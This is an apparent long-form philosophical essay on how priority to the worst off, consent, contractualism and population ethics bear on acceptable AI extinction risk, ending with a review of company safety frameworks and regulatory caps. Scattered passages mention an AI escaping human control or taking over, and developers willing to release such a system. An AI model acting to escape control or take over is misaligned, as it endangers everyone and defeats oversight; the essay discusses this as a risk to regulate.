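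For very small risks, the wider comparison makes more sense. Nobody could show that each new power station or medicine benefits every person it might harm, and people who lose slightly from one may gain from the next. A 10% risk of death is too large to be offset in this way. The woman also doesn't put the company's owners in comparable danger, so the arrangement lacks the reciprocity that makes driving acceptable.

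Hansson calls the condition preliminary and gives no measure of a fair share. Rawls's difference principle could supply one, but a less demanding standard might be enough. Under either standard, the company can answer her complaint by lowering the risk or by making sure she shares in the benefits. A promise to share them later is worth little to her unless someone can enforce it once the company is rich and powerful.

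### Consent

If a risk required the agreement of everyone affected, people would block one another until hardly anyone could do anything, even though agreement is the simplest way to justify a risk to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk points out that any resident could ban driving in a town. With a risk to all of humanity, billions of people would each have a veto.

Philosophers have tried to replace actual consent with the agreement people would reach under ideal conditions, for example behind a veil of ignorance. Hansson replies that people who reason differently about risk might not agree even then. If they agree only because they all follow the same decision rule, that rule determines the outcome and their consent adds nothing.

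People accept some dangers by choosing a product or a job, but this does little to justify a risk of extinction, since people who refuse to use AI face the same danger as those who use it. Coxon, for example, could leave his job but would still be exposed to the risk he described. A vote would give people some say, and a government that licensed a risky system after a public debate could better justify imposing the risk than a company that decided alone. But voters in one country can't consent for people elsewhere, and a majority that expects to gain can outvote a minority that doesn't.

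Contractualists can object to the way someone imposes a risk as well as to the harm it might do. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people point a six-chambered gun with five bullets at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger once, as long as they pay for any injury. Even with full compensation, people could reject this rule because it would be unfair or threaten their autonomy, apart from any harm it caused. Developers who launch an AI system, unlike the shooter, may hope to benefit everyone. But if they keep the danger secret or ignore objections, the people they put at risk have a complaint even if nothing goes wrong.

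### Compensation when the harm is death

In Endörfer's example, $500,000 would leave Jeb no worse off than if the accident had never happened. Airlines could pay that amount to each injured person, or pay 50 cents in advance to each of the ten million people at risk. Either scheme would cost about $5 million. Both have the same expected value for Jeb, so if he is indifferent to risk, an ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer one to the other. Endörfer calls this callous, because the airlines could give Jeb 50 cents and owe him nothing more after he loses his arm.

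Ex ante contractualists could reply that other people would still have a duty to help Jeb. Endörfer answers with a dilemma. If the duty is only to take him to hospital, he ends up much worse off than he could have been. If it is to restore him to his earlier position, an ex post contractualist could permit flying too, and the ex ante version loses its main advantage of forbidding less.

A better reply is that most people dislike risk and would choose insurance over 50 cents. Endörfer points out that a large enough advance payment, for example $10,000, would change their minds. But paying ten million people that much would cost $100 billion, and whoever had to pay could reasonably prefer to insure the victims. Endörfer responds that each payer's share could be small if enough people split the cost. His response makes the objection harder to avoid in principle, but in practice ex ante contractualists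 would usually have good reason to insist on insurance.

After a fatal accident, money can at least support the victim's family, but extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. The only possible compensation is a benefit that people get before the disaster or if it never happens.

Compensating outsiders could work for very small risks. If 500 million users each gain $50 from the AI system and 500 million outsiders face a one-in-a-million risk, each user could give an outsider $10 and still be $40 better off. If only a million of these billion people are users, each would have to pay about $10,000 for a benefit worth $50. Requiring compensation would therefore stop the project in the third row of the table, which the ex ante contractualist permitted.

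At a 10% risk, the same rate would make compensation $1 million a person, or $8,000 trillion for eight billion people. That is many times what the world produces in a year, and most people would want more than a proportional payment for so large a risk. Very poor people might accept much less because they need the money badly, not because their lives matter less to them. A market in such risks would therefore make it cheapest to endanger the worst off.

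### Would the same objection stop people driving?

If any risk of death to an outsider were enough to forbid an activity, almost everything we do would be wrong. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues that many supposed alternatives to aggregation are themselves forms of aggregation. Fried thinks the rest work only in a few unusual cases, and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary conduct that puts others at some risk.

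Discounting complaints by their probability avoids this result, but it also permits the project in the third row of the table. Hansson responds by appealing to reciprocity. A pedestrian who never drives still benefits from ambulances and deliveries, and can share in a fair traffic system without gaining from every journey that endangers them.

Endörfer defends ex post contractualism differently. Full compensation can remove an injured person's complaint, so the ex post view could permit flying over Jeb if the airlines insure him. When the harm is death, the contractualist can compare deaths on both sides. If speeding ambulances are expected to kill one person and save two, the second person saved breaks the tie. But if falling debris would kill Jeb and the passengers would lose only convenience, Endörfer accepts that we should not draw flight paths over people's homes. This is demanding,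 but he thinks it is less callous than knowingly letting people die for minor benefits. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with.

Supporters of AI can also use the ambulance argument. If superintelligence would prevent deaths from disease and ageing, the contractualist has to weigh deaths against deaths, and a complaint from the people at risk doesn't settle the matter alone. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about that many people will die in the next 13 years. The comparison is rough, because many of the people who die in those years will have had long lives, and launching superintelligence could not save all of them. It also leaves out the difference between killing people and failing to cure them, which matters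 to many contractualists.

Someone could object to the risk from AI and still accept every ordinary risk of modern life, including driving. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, an American's chance of dying in a car accident is roughly 0.1% per decade, about a hundredth of Hubinger's estimate for AI. Almost everyone also benefits from roads, and governments have decades of accident records to guide them.

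### Funding safety and imposing danger

Contractualists may object strongly to a catastrophic gamble yet find little reason to pay for research that makes it slightly safer. In Curran's main example, a philanthropist named Arthur can either save ten patients from almost certain death or fund AI safety research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. In expectation, the research would save 50 lives, so a utilitarian would fund it.

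Ex ante, each patient has almost a whole life at stake, while each citizen would gain only a one-in-two-million better chance of survival. Comparing complaints one by one therefore favours the patients. Limited aggregation could change this only if the citizens' complaints were relevant to the patients'. To test whether they are, Curran describes a man who sees a child choking across a dangerous road. The man is required to cross and help, despite a tiny risk that a car will kill him. Curran argues that if so small a risk doesn't excuse the man from helping, it can't give the citizens a claim to priority over the dying patients.

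The ex post view, which looks at how many people will die, would favour the research if the citizens' risks were independent, since about 100 would then die without the research and 50 with it. But the catastrophe would kill all the citizens together, and it will almost certainly never happen. Curran discounts each of the 100 million possible complaints by its improbability, which leaves them as weak as before. Arthur can't tell the patients that their deaths will save 50 others, because the research will most likely save nobody.

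A critic could instead decide which complaints are relevant before discounting them. The citizens' deaths would then count alongside the patients' and could outweigh them because there are more citizens. Curran replies that this would also forbid a new air route that saves many passengers time but exposes an island's only inhabitant to a tiny risk. Curran leaves the conflict unresolved. A plausible theory should require us to save the man on the railway track even if this inconveniences a crowd, and should also let us guard against catastrophe, but there may be no theory that consistently does both.

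Rethink Priorities applies similar reasoning to charitable giving, using the ex ante version of contractualism:

1. We should prevent a few grave harms before any number of comparatively tiny ones.
2. The same goes for probabilities, so removing one person's large risk of death comes before removing tiny risks of death for many others.
3. Helping the global poor, for example with bed nets against malaria, removes larger individual risks than trying to prevent extinction.

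It illustrates the second step with Amy, who has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people who each have a 1% chance. Removing Amy's risk would prevent half an expected death, and removing the others' risks would prevent two. Rethink Priorities thinks Amy's claim probably takes priority.

The third step depends on the figures. Rethink Priorities makes the common assumption that an effort to prevent extinction might lower the risk by one in 10,000. If a bed net lowers a particular child's risk of death by one percentage point, that child's claim is 100 times as strong as the claim of anyone the safety work protects. The figure for the net is only an illustration, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges that each possible recipient's risk may fall by much less when nobody knows who will get a net. It also concedes that safety work takes priority if AI is dangerous enough to people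 now alive and the work reduces that danger enough, though it doubts that most people should believe both conditions are met.

Both arguments concern what donors should fund, so they don't show that it is permissible for companies to create the danger. A person may have only a weak claim on a philanthropist who could lower their risk by one in 10,000, but a strong complaint against a company that raises it by 10 percentage points. By Curran's test, a 10% risk of death is surely relevant to other people's deaths, because few of us think someone must take such a risk to save a stranger. The poor people Rethink Priorities wants to help would also have this complaint.

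Without some aggregation, however, even a 10% risk might not rule out the launch. Suppose a patient has one year to live and would get 40 more if AI succeeds. With a 10% risk of universal death, the launch raises the patient's life expectancy by about 36 years. A healthy person who has 40 years left and would gain nothing from AI loses only four years of life expectancy. An ex ante contractualist who compares the two would side with the patient, even if billions of healthy people stood to lose. Limited aggregation avoids this by adding up the billions of four-year losses. The contractualist could also hold that endangering the healthy needs a stronger justification than leaving the patient uncured. Rethink Priorities makes the related point that harming some people to help others is harder to justify than helping one group instead of another.

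Finally, a company could argue that it adds very little to the danger because its rivals would build the technology anyway. Each person's complaint against that company could then be very weak, even if the companies together created a 10% risk. But Scanlon's test applies to principles for the general regulation of behaviour. A principle that let every company add its share would expose people to the whole risk, and they could object to it for that reason.

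## How do people not yet born change the answer?

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would cut short some eight billion lives and prevent all later generations from living. Most of the calculations so far leave those generations out, and Bostrom does so deliberately by counting only people who will exist anyway. Priority to the worst off doesn't settle whether to leave them out. Someone who never exists has no life that could go badly, and so is not among the worst off, but a planner might still care that good lives never happen.

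### Adding up missing lives

A person-affecting prioritarian counts only what living people would lose. A total prioritarian adds up g(w) for everyone who ever lives, so extinction lowers the score by the total value of the lives it prevents. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, sets g at zero for a life that is neither better nor worse than never existing. This choice matters only when one outcome has more people than another, because with a fixed population, adding a constant to everyone's g doesn't change the ranking.

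With the square root, a future life at 100 adds 10 to the score and a present life at 25 adds 5. The future life counts twice as much, while a utilitarian would count it four times as much. Priority therefore reduces the advantage of a happier future, but ten times as many future people still add ten times as much to the score. Tarsney and Thomas (2022) point out in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that numbers matter in this way on any view that adds up a separate value for each life. Such views can justify very large sacrifices to prevent extinction.

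Suppose the mild catastrophe in the society of rich and poor is extinction. The poor die with a lifetime well-being of 16 instead of 25, and the rich with 64 instead of 81. For each pair of one poor and one rich person alive today, n later people who would have had a lifetime well-being of 100 never exist. Success would raise the poor to 44 and do nothing for later generations. For each pair, a utilitarian weighs a gain of 19 against a loss of 26 + 100n, and a total prioritarian weighs a gain of 1.63 against a loss of 2 + 10n.

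| Later people per pair alive today | Utilitarian break-even risk | Total prioritarian break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 45% |
| 1 | 13% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.019% | 0.016% |

A person-affecting prioritarian would accept a 45% risk in every row. The total prioritarian is more willing to gamble than the utilitarian when only living people count, but slightly less willing once later people count too. This is because when someone is never born, all the units of well-being in their life are lost, including the lowest ones, which carry the most weight. A unit in a life that runs from 0 to 100 has an average weight of 1/10, compared with 1/11.6 for a unit that the poor gain.

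The limits shrink towards zero only because later generations gain nothing from AI in this example. If success also raised each of their lives from 100 to 121, the utilitarian limit would approach about 17% as their number grew, and the prioritarian limit about 9%. A planner could also discount later people's well-being, but Adler and Treich reject this because it favours people merely for being born earlier.

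### The level at which a new life counts as good

If we judge populations by adding up lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members have excellent lives. Parfit called the utilitarian version of this result the repugnant conclusion. Giving priority to the worst off makes the problem worse. If each life's score is the square root of its well-being, eleven people at 1 score 11 in total and outweigh one person at 100, who scores 10. A utilitarian would need more than 100 people at 1 to outweigh that person.

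A planner can avoid this by setting a critical level, c, at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Each life then contributes g(w) − g(c). With a critical level of 25, a future life at 100 adds 5 points instead of 10, and a life at 16 subtracts a point. If there are ten later people per pair, the break-even risk rises from 1.8% to 2.4% for the utilitarian and from 1.6% to 3.0% for the prioritarian. Priority now raises the break-even risk because the critical level removes the lowest and most heavily weighted part of each missing life.

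But a life at 16 is still worth living. If adding such a life makes the world worse, a large enough population with decent lives would be worse than a population in torment. Tarsney and Thomas think such drawbacks are arguably more serious than the repugnant conclusion.

Adler and Treich add that a prioritarian needs to set two other levels as well as the critical level. One is the level of a life just worth living, and the other is the zero point of the Atkinson function, where the weight on an extra unit becomes infinite. They find it plausible to put the zero point lowest and the critical level highest. The square-root example put all three at zero. If the zero point were 21 units lower and the other two levels stayed at zero, a life at 100 would count 2.9 times as much as a life at 25, instead of twice as much.

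Averaging the scores instead of adding them seems to avoid the problem of numbers. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with a well-being of 1. Raising them all to 2 brings the average to 2, and no number of additional people at 1.5 would raise it that far. But Adler and Treich note that creating someone whose life is worse than nothing can raise the average if other people's lives are bad enough.

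Averaging well-being may not reduce the importance of extinction. Tarsney and Thomas show this by including in the average everyone whom a choice doesn't affect, such as past people and animals. If there are Z such lives, with average well-being c, adding n lives with average well-being w changes the overall average by n(w − c)/(Z + n). When Z is much larger than n, this change is almost proportional to n, as if the planner were adding up how far each new life's well-being is above or below a critical level of c. So many animals have already lived that a planner who averages could care about the number of future people nearly as much as one who adds.

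### Can possible people complain?

Ex ante priority is harder to extend to later generations because it requires an expected well-being for each person, and some of these people may never exist. Alex Voorhoeve and Marc Fleurbaey proposed using each person's expected well-being assuming that they exist. Their measure adds a concave function of this expected well-being to the person's actual well-being.

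Nebel (2017), in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, objects to Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's measure with a medical case. If a patient has a rare condition, she will have a child called Cat, whose wellbeing would be 1. Otherwise she will have a different child, Dan, whose wellbeing would be 81. Her doctor could intervene so that she has Cat whether or not she has the condition, but the child's wellbeing would then be one unit lower in either case. It seems obvious that the doctor should not intervene. Yet if the probability of the condition is 55% and the concave function is a square root, the measure favours intervening by 42 to 41.6, because intervening gives Cat better prospects.

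Nebel's alternative, person-affecting prioritarianism, is based on complaints. You have a complaint against a choice if you would have fared better under another option and the choice did not maximise your expected well-being given that you exist. Your complaint is stronger the more you lose and the worse off you are. On this view, we should choose the option with the weakest complaints, discounted by their probability, and consider which option is best overall only if nobody has a significant complaint.

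Suppose one child will be born, with equal chances of being Ann or Bob. A safe policy gives either child 49. A risky policy gives Ann nothing if she is born, and gives Bob slightly more than 98 if he is. Nebel would choose the safe policy because, under the risky one, Ann could complain that we had sacrificed her interests for Bob's. If Ann were going to be born either way and had an equal chance of each outcome, the risky policy would be in her interests and she could not complain about it.

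Nebel's view avoids the repugnant conclusion because people who never exist can't complain, but for the same reason it doesn't protect generations who never come to exist. If a launch improved the prospects of everyone alive, they would have a complaint only against refusing it, so Nebel's rule would favour launching, however many later lives extinction would prevent.

The rule also has trouble with later generations who do exist. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, assigns numbers to one of Parfit's environmental cases. Conserving the environment leaves both present and future people at 100. Exploiting it leaves present people at 110 and a different set of future people at 50. The people at 50 would not have existed under conservation, so only present people can complain, and they would complain about conservation. A rushed AI launch that left our successors a damaged world could escape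 criticism in the same way. Nebel allows that the rule's supporters might let the overall good outweigh complaints in some cases, and this seems to be one where they should.

### What one generation owes the next

Rawls handled later generations with a separate principle of just savings. Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, explains that the principle requires saving only until society can afford secure just institutions. Utilitarian models can require much more. The economist Kenneth Arrow discussed one in which the best policy saves at least two-thirds of output for later people.

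Rawls had difficulty deriving even the modest duty. The parties behind his veil of ignorance know that they all belong to the same generation. Nothing they decide can change whether earlier generations saved, so self-interested parties would save nothing. Rawls first responded by assuming that the parties were heads of families who cared about their descendants. The forum post *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* recounts the objections English published in 1977. She objected that this assumption conflicts with Rawls's aim of assuming as little as possible about what the parties care about, that some people have no children, and that nothing in the argument fixes how much parents care. Rawls later had the parties choose the principle they would want earlier generations to have followed.

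Mogensen thinks this works if the parties treat their own choice as evidence of what earlier generations did. Choosing to save nothing would then be bad news, because it would suggest that they had inherited nothing.

This reasoning supports saving better than it supports caution about extinction. The parties know they exist, so humanity must have survived every gamble earlier generations took. They might wish their predecessors had gambled more, since they could have inherited the winnings. The post on English suggests giving possible people a place behind the veil, where they would presumably prefer a good life to none. Mogensen sees a problem with any such agreement: we can't coherently imagine people choosing between options when some of those options would mean they had never existed. The savings principle gives a clearer reason to avoid a disaster that leaves survivors without working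 institutions.

### Futures that contain terrible lives

Some future lives could be worse than nothing, and prioritarians give these especially heavy weight. Mogensen points out that if g is strictly concave, a life with wellbeing below zero subtracts more value than a life equally far above zero adds.

The square root can't handle negative numbers, but the exponential function can. With nonexistence at zero, one version is

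g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/100).

A life at 100 scores 0.63 and a life at −100 scores −1.72, so it takes 2.7 good lives to offset one bad one. Suppose one future life in five is at −100 and the rest are at 100. This future is worth 60% as much to a utilitarian as one in which every life is good, but only 26% as much to this prioritarian. The prioritarian would consider the future worse than extinction if more than about 27% of lives were bad, while a utilitarian would do so only if more than half were.

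A prioritarian who expects some terrible lives therefore thinks less would be lost in extinction and may accept a higher risk of it, but would accept a much lower risk of an AI that kept people alive in torment or permanent servitude. A limit on the combined probability of all these disasters would not distinguish between them.

How good the future looks also depends on whose welfare counts. Mogensen includes animals and cites Todd May's argument that human extinction might be desirable because people cause animals so much torment.

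Caring only about the worst-off life seems to support extinction more directly. A commenter on the post about English argues that the difference principle would endorse extinction, because some future people will probably have terrible lives and extinction would prevent those lives. The commenter allows for exceptions if dying out would itself involve worse lives than any that would have followed, or if human survival would prevent still worse lives among animals.

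The post's author replies, much as Rawls did to Harsanyi, that the principle is meant for institutions. If it applied to every act, it would forbid almost everything, including having a child who turned out to be poor. The reader's reasoning about the minimum also has a problem, because if the planner considers everyone who has ever lived, the worst life may already be in the past, and extinction can't improve it. The planner then has to care about the number of bad lives too, and would need a further reason to give no weight to the good ones. An ordinary prioritarian lets enough good lives outweigh a bad one.

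Telic egalitarians face a similar argument against new births, because every new generation brings new inequalities. A population with one person at well-being 10 and 999 at 20 has 999 unequal pairs, while a population with one person at each level has only one. A planner who adds up the gaps between people therefore considers the larger population much less equal. But the Gini coefficient, which adjusts for population size and average well-being, is 0.0005 for the larger population and 0.17 for the smaller one. A planner could also count equality as a positive good, and the larger population has 498,501 equal pairs. Mogensen nevertheless thinks the argument's assumptions are credible if telic egalitarianism is. Prioritarians can ignore the argument, since they don't consider inequality bad in itself.

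### Would happier machines have a stronger claim?

The people who would never be born if humanity went extinct might not be the only possible beneficiaries. If AI systems can have well-being, they might gain far more of it from the same resources than people do. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a being, which he called a utility monster, as an objection to utilitarianism. Carl Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could be real examples, because they might take few resources to copy and might experience hundreds of years of life in a short time.

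Hong asks what would happen if the resources that support one happy person could instead support ten AIs, each with 100 times that person's well-being. Replacing the person raises total well-being, average well-being and the prioritarian score. If the person's well-being is w, the prioritarian score rises from √w to 10 × √(100w), which is 100 times as much, while the utilitarian total rises by a factor of 1,000. Repeating the replacement leaves no people at all. A critical level doesn't change this result unless it is set above the AIs' well-being, and then every human life would also count as making the world worse.

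If AIs that killed everyone went on to have as many good lives as the people who were never born would have had, a total prioritarian would count no loss beyond the present generation's. The acceptable risk of extinction in the earlier example would then return to 45%, however many later people there might have been. But with ten later people per pair, a 10% chance of equally good successors would raise the limit only from 1.6% to 1.7%. Nobody knows whether AIs can have well-being, and an AI that escaped human control might not use its power to create happy lives of any kind.

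Nebel's view offers living people some protection, since they could complain about being displaced while AIs that nobody had built could not. But it would not protect humanity's future if people gradually stopped having children. Hong tries to protect it by giving priority to groups. The score is

g(total well-being of people) + g(total well-being of AIs).

If AIs turn resources into well-being 1,000 times as efficiently as people, a square-root function gives people about 0.1% of all resources, while a logarithmic function gives them half. People keep a share because AIs already have so much well-being that giving them more adds little to the score.

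The results depend on how we divide beings into groups. If everyone is a separate group, Hong's view becomes ordinary prioritarianism. Dividing one group in two can also raise the score for no good reason, because √500 + √500 is about 45, while √1,000 is about 32. Hong therefore holds that we can't compare outcomes that contain different groups. But then a world with only people is neither better nor worse than one with both people and AIs, and creating a new group by oppressing some people doesn't make the world worse.

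Group priority can even work against the worst-off individuals. Hong imagines a handful of royals and a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Because the masses have more well-being in total than the royals, group priority could favor creating one more royal over doubling everyone else's well-being. Hong accepts some results like this for the sake of human survival, but someone who cares about badly-off people has less reason to accept them.

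In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that the danger is already practical because many people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism and might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. If voters decided to keep people in control of society, a utilitarian developer who thought this would sacrifice too much AI well-being might still release a system that could take over. Hendrycks also criticises Shulman and Bostrom's proposed compromise, which gives AIs 99.99% of resources and people 0.01%. Hong's square-root rule produces the same split if AIs are 10,000 times as efficient as people.

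The evidence about what developers believe is thin. Hendrycks lists social and professional ties between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. He accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. He also cites a figure of about 10% for the share of AI professionals who are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, but this is a personal estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, rather than a survey result.

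Readers in the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* replied that a utilitarian can favour human survival, for instance because AIs may feel nothing or may suffer. One complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality only because he dislikes its implications, and that slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason. This criticism is fair, but it does not answer the worry about developers. If total utilitarians became confident that AIs would be much happier than people, their principle would require them to accept a far higher risk of human extinction. Hong's argument shows that replacing utilitarianism with ordinary prioritarianism would not prevent this.

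Hendrycks recommends Eigenism, a theory in which each person's concern for others depends on how closely they are connected to them. It gives people a reason to keep humanity going, but it fits badly with priority to the worst off. A developer in a rich country may have little connection to a poor farmer on another continent, and Eigenism would then give the farmer's life less weight, no matter how badly it was going.

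## How could priority to the worst off be built into AI risk limits?

A government that has decided how much weight the worst off deserve still needs a rule that a regulator can enforce. In older industries, such rules are often stated as probabilities. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

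*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of performance that triggers extra safeguards. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much expected harm a model adds, and Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) points out that the same model could therefore trigger one company's safeguards and not another's.

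Many companies also measure marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as their own previous model or a competitor's. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparisons with earlier AI can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal. If each model were allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk could more than double after eight models, even though each one passed the test.

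### How the company frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. In July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies, including five of those 12, for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

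| Company | Framework score, 2025 | Of which: risk analysis and evaluation | Framework grade, 2026 | Overall safety grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D | F |

The other four companies in the 2026 index had not published a framework. Both assessments rely mainly on what companies disclose, so a company could be safer or more dangerous in practice than its grade suggests.

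Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated how likely a severe harm could be before it became unacceptable, which is the most important gap for a planner who wants to protect the worst off. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and xAI's line for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Neither company says what probability of such an event it would tolerate. The 2026 panel again found that thresholds were rarely quantitative. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

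### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a stated limit. Its fourth commitment, as summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires companies to specify their criteria for accepting systemic risks, judge whether a model meets them, and use that judgment to decide whether to go ahead. Companies must also leave a safety margin for testing errors, later gains in capability and safeguard failures. But each company writes its own criteria, and its risk estimates can be as vague as "moderate". Signing the code is also optional, since companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

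Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover. In October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of who inside a company must own, monitor and check systemic risks. The analysis does not set a maximum level for those risks.

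Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They set no maximum probability, and they put an accident that kills 51 people in the same legal category as human extinction. Neither law gives extra weight to people who are badly off. A regulator could add this weight in at least four ways.

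### A cap for the most exposed person

The simplest way is to cap the risk that any one person may face. Britain's Health and Safety Executive justified such caps on grounds of equity in its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It reasoned that everyone is entitled to a certain level of protection, so benefits to other people cannot normally justify exposing someone to a risk above the cap. According to Rheinberger and Treich, regulators who use caps usually discard every policy that breaks them and then apply cost-benefit analysis to the rest.

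A cap gives priority ex ante, because it protects whoever has the worst prospects from the activity. The protection doesn't depend on how well off that person is otherwise, so a millionaire who lives next to a reactor gets the same protection as a poor neighbour. To apply the cap, a regulator has to know each person's risk from all sources of the same kind. If ten AI companies each imposed an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, everyone would face a risk of about 1 in 1,000, so the regulator would have to limit the total risk and divide that limit among the companies.

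When a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk equals the probability of the catastrophe, so a cap on individual risk also caps that probability. The British nuclear figure would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, or about 1% over a century. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years averages more than 1% a year, over 100 times the cap.

The cap would still be lax in another way, because it permits the same individual risk whether an accident could kill one neighbour or eight billion people. Several European countries therefore also limit how often accidents of each size may happen. The regulator draws a line on a graph of frequency against deaths, and a steeper line means greater aversion to catastrophe. With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people may happen a tenth as often, while a slope of 2, which is catastrophe-averse,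 allows it only a hundredth as often.

Such a line gives extreme results for extinction. Suppose a regulator tolerates accidents that kill 100 or more people once in 10,000 years. A line with a slope of 1 would then allow an event that kills eight billion people only once in 800 billion years. Nobody could show that any technology met that standard. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical basis, and the objection is hard to answer when a regulator extends the line from industrial accidents to human extinction.

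A cap can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 0.8% of the world's population each year. An AI that halved this rate would lower the average person's yearly risk of death by 0.4 percentage points, but the cap would forbid it if it also carried a 0.02% yearly risk of killing everyone. Forbidding it may be right for the sake of later generations or because nobody consented to the risk, but is much harder to justify to a dying patient as priority to the worst off.

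### Weights in cost-benefit analysis

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a dollar counts the same whoever receives it. Distributional weights change this by multiplying each person's gain or loss, B, by a number that is larger for poorer people:

weighted net benefit = a₁B₁ + a₂B₂ + … + a_N B_N, where aᵢ = (m / yᵢ)^ε.

Here yᵢ is a person's income, m is the median income, and ε measures how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer. The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's *Green Book* used 1.3 for ε, which gives someone on half the median income a weight of about 2.5. In the United States, the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the government's guidance on regulatory analysis, allowed agencies to use weights based on an ε of 1.4. President Trump ordered it withdrawn in January 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which has agencies describe distributional effects separately.

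These official weights reflect only the diminishing marginal utility of income, so a utilitarian could accept all of them. Adler and colleagues note that weights can also include aversion to inequality in well-being itself. A prioritarian would multiply aᵢ by a second factor, the slope of g at the person's level of well-being. In the society of rich and poor, square-root priority counts a small gain in well-being 1.8 times as much for the poor as for the rich. If the rich had four times the income of the poor, a dollar to the poor would be worth 6 times as much as a dollar to the rich using the British figure alone, and 11 times as much with priority added.

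Deaths need separate treatment. Rich people will pay more than poor people for the same reduction in risk, but agencies normally use one value of life for everyone. An analyst who multiplied that single value by the British weights would count a poor person's death as six times as bad as the death of someone with four times the income. The weights are meant for amounts of money. If the analyst applied them to what each person would pay for safety, they would largely cancel the effect of income, and the analyst could then add priority to the worst off.

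Even correct weights can't be relied on for a catastrophe, because analysts set them at people's current levels of well-being. Square-root priority gives a unit of well-being a weight of 1/10 for the poor today and 1/18 for the rich. Suppose the poor would gain 19 units from success, while the deep catastrophe would take 21 from the poor and 72 from the rich. With today's weights, the gain is worth 1.9 and the loss 6.1, so the break-even risk is 24%. The full prioritarian calculation gave 15%, because each further unit lost counts for more as people become worse off. The utilitarian limit was 17%, so fixed weights would make a planner less cautious than a utilitarian, even though square-root priority, properly applied, calls for more caution.

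The method therefore suits smaller harms better. Anterola and colleagues propose limits on the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They calculate this harm by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage per success. If a regulator measured the damage in unweighted dollars, stealing $1 million from a large bank would count as much as stealing 10,000 poor families' savings of $100 each. Weights would correct that, provided the regulator knew who the victims were likely to be.

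### A share for the people at risk

A regulator could also refuse a licence unless everyone who bears the risk can expect to gain on balance, which would put Hansson's condition on imposing risks into law. The highest permissible risk would then be the break-even risk of whichever group has the lowest. In the society of rich and poor, the mild catastrophe takes 9 units from each poor person and 17 from each rich one, and success brings 19 units for each pair. If all 19 go to one group, the limit is zero, because the other group bears the risk and gains nothing. An equal split raises the limit to 36%, the level at which the rich break even.

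The split that allows the most risk gives the rich 12.4 units and the poor 6.6, in proportion to what each could lose. The limit is then 42%, the same as the utilitarian limit. A company that wanted approval for a dangerous system would have a reason to offer the larger share to people who are already well off. The condition protects everyone's prospects, but it gives no priority to the worst off unless the regulator adds a rule for dividing the gains, such as Rawls's difference principle.

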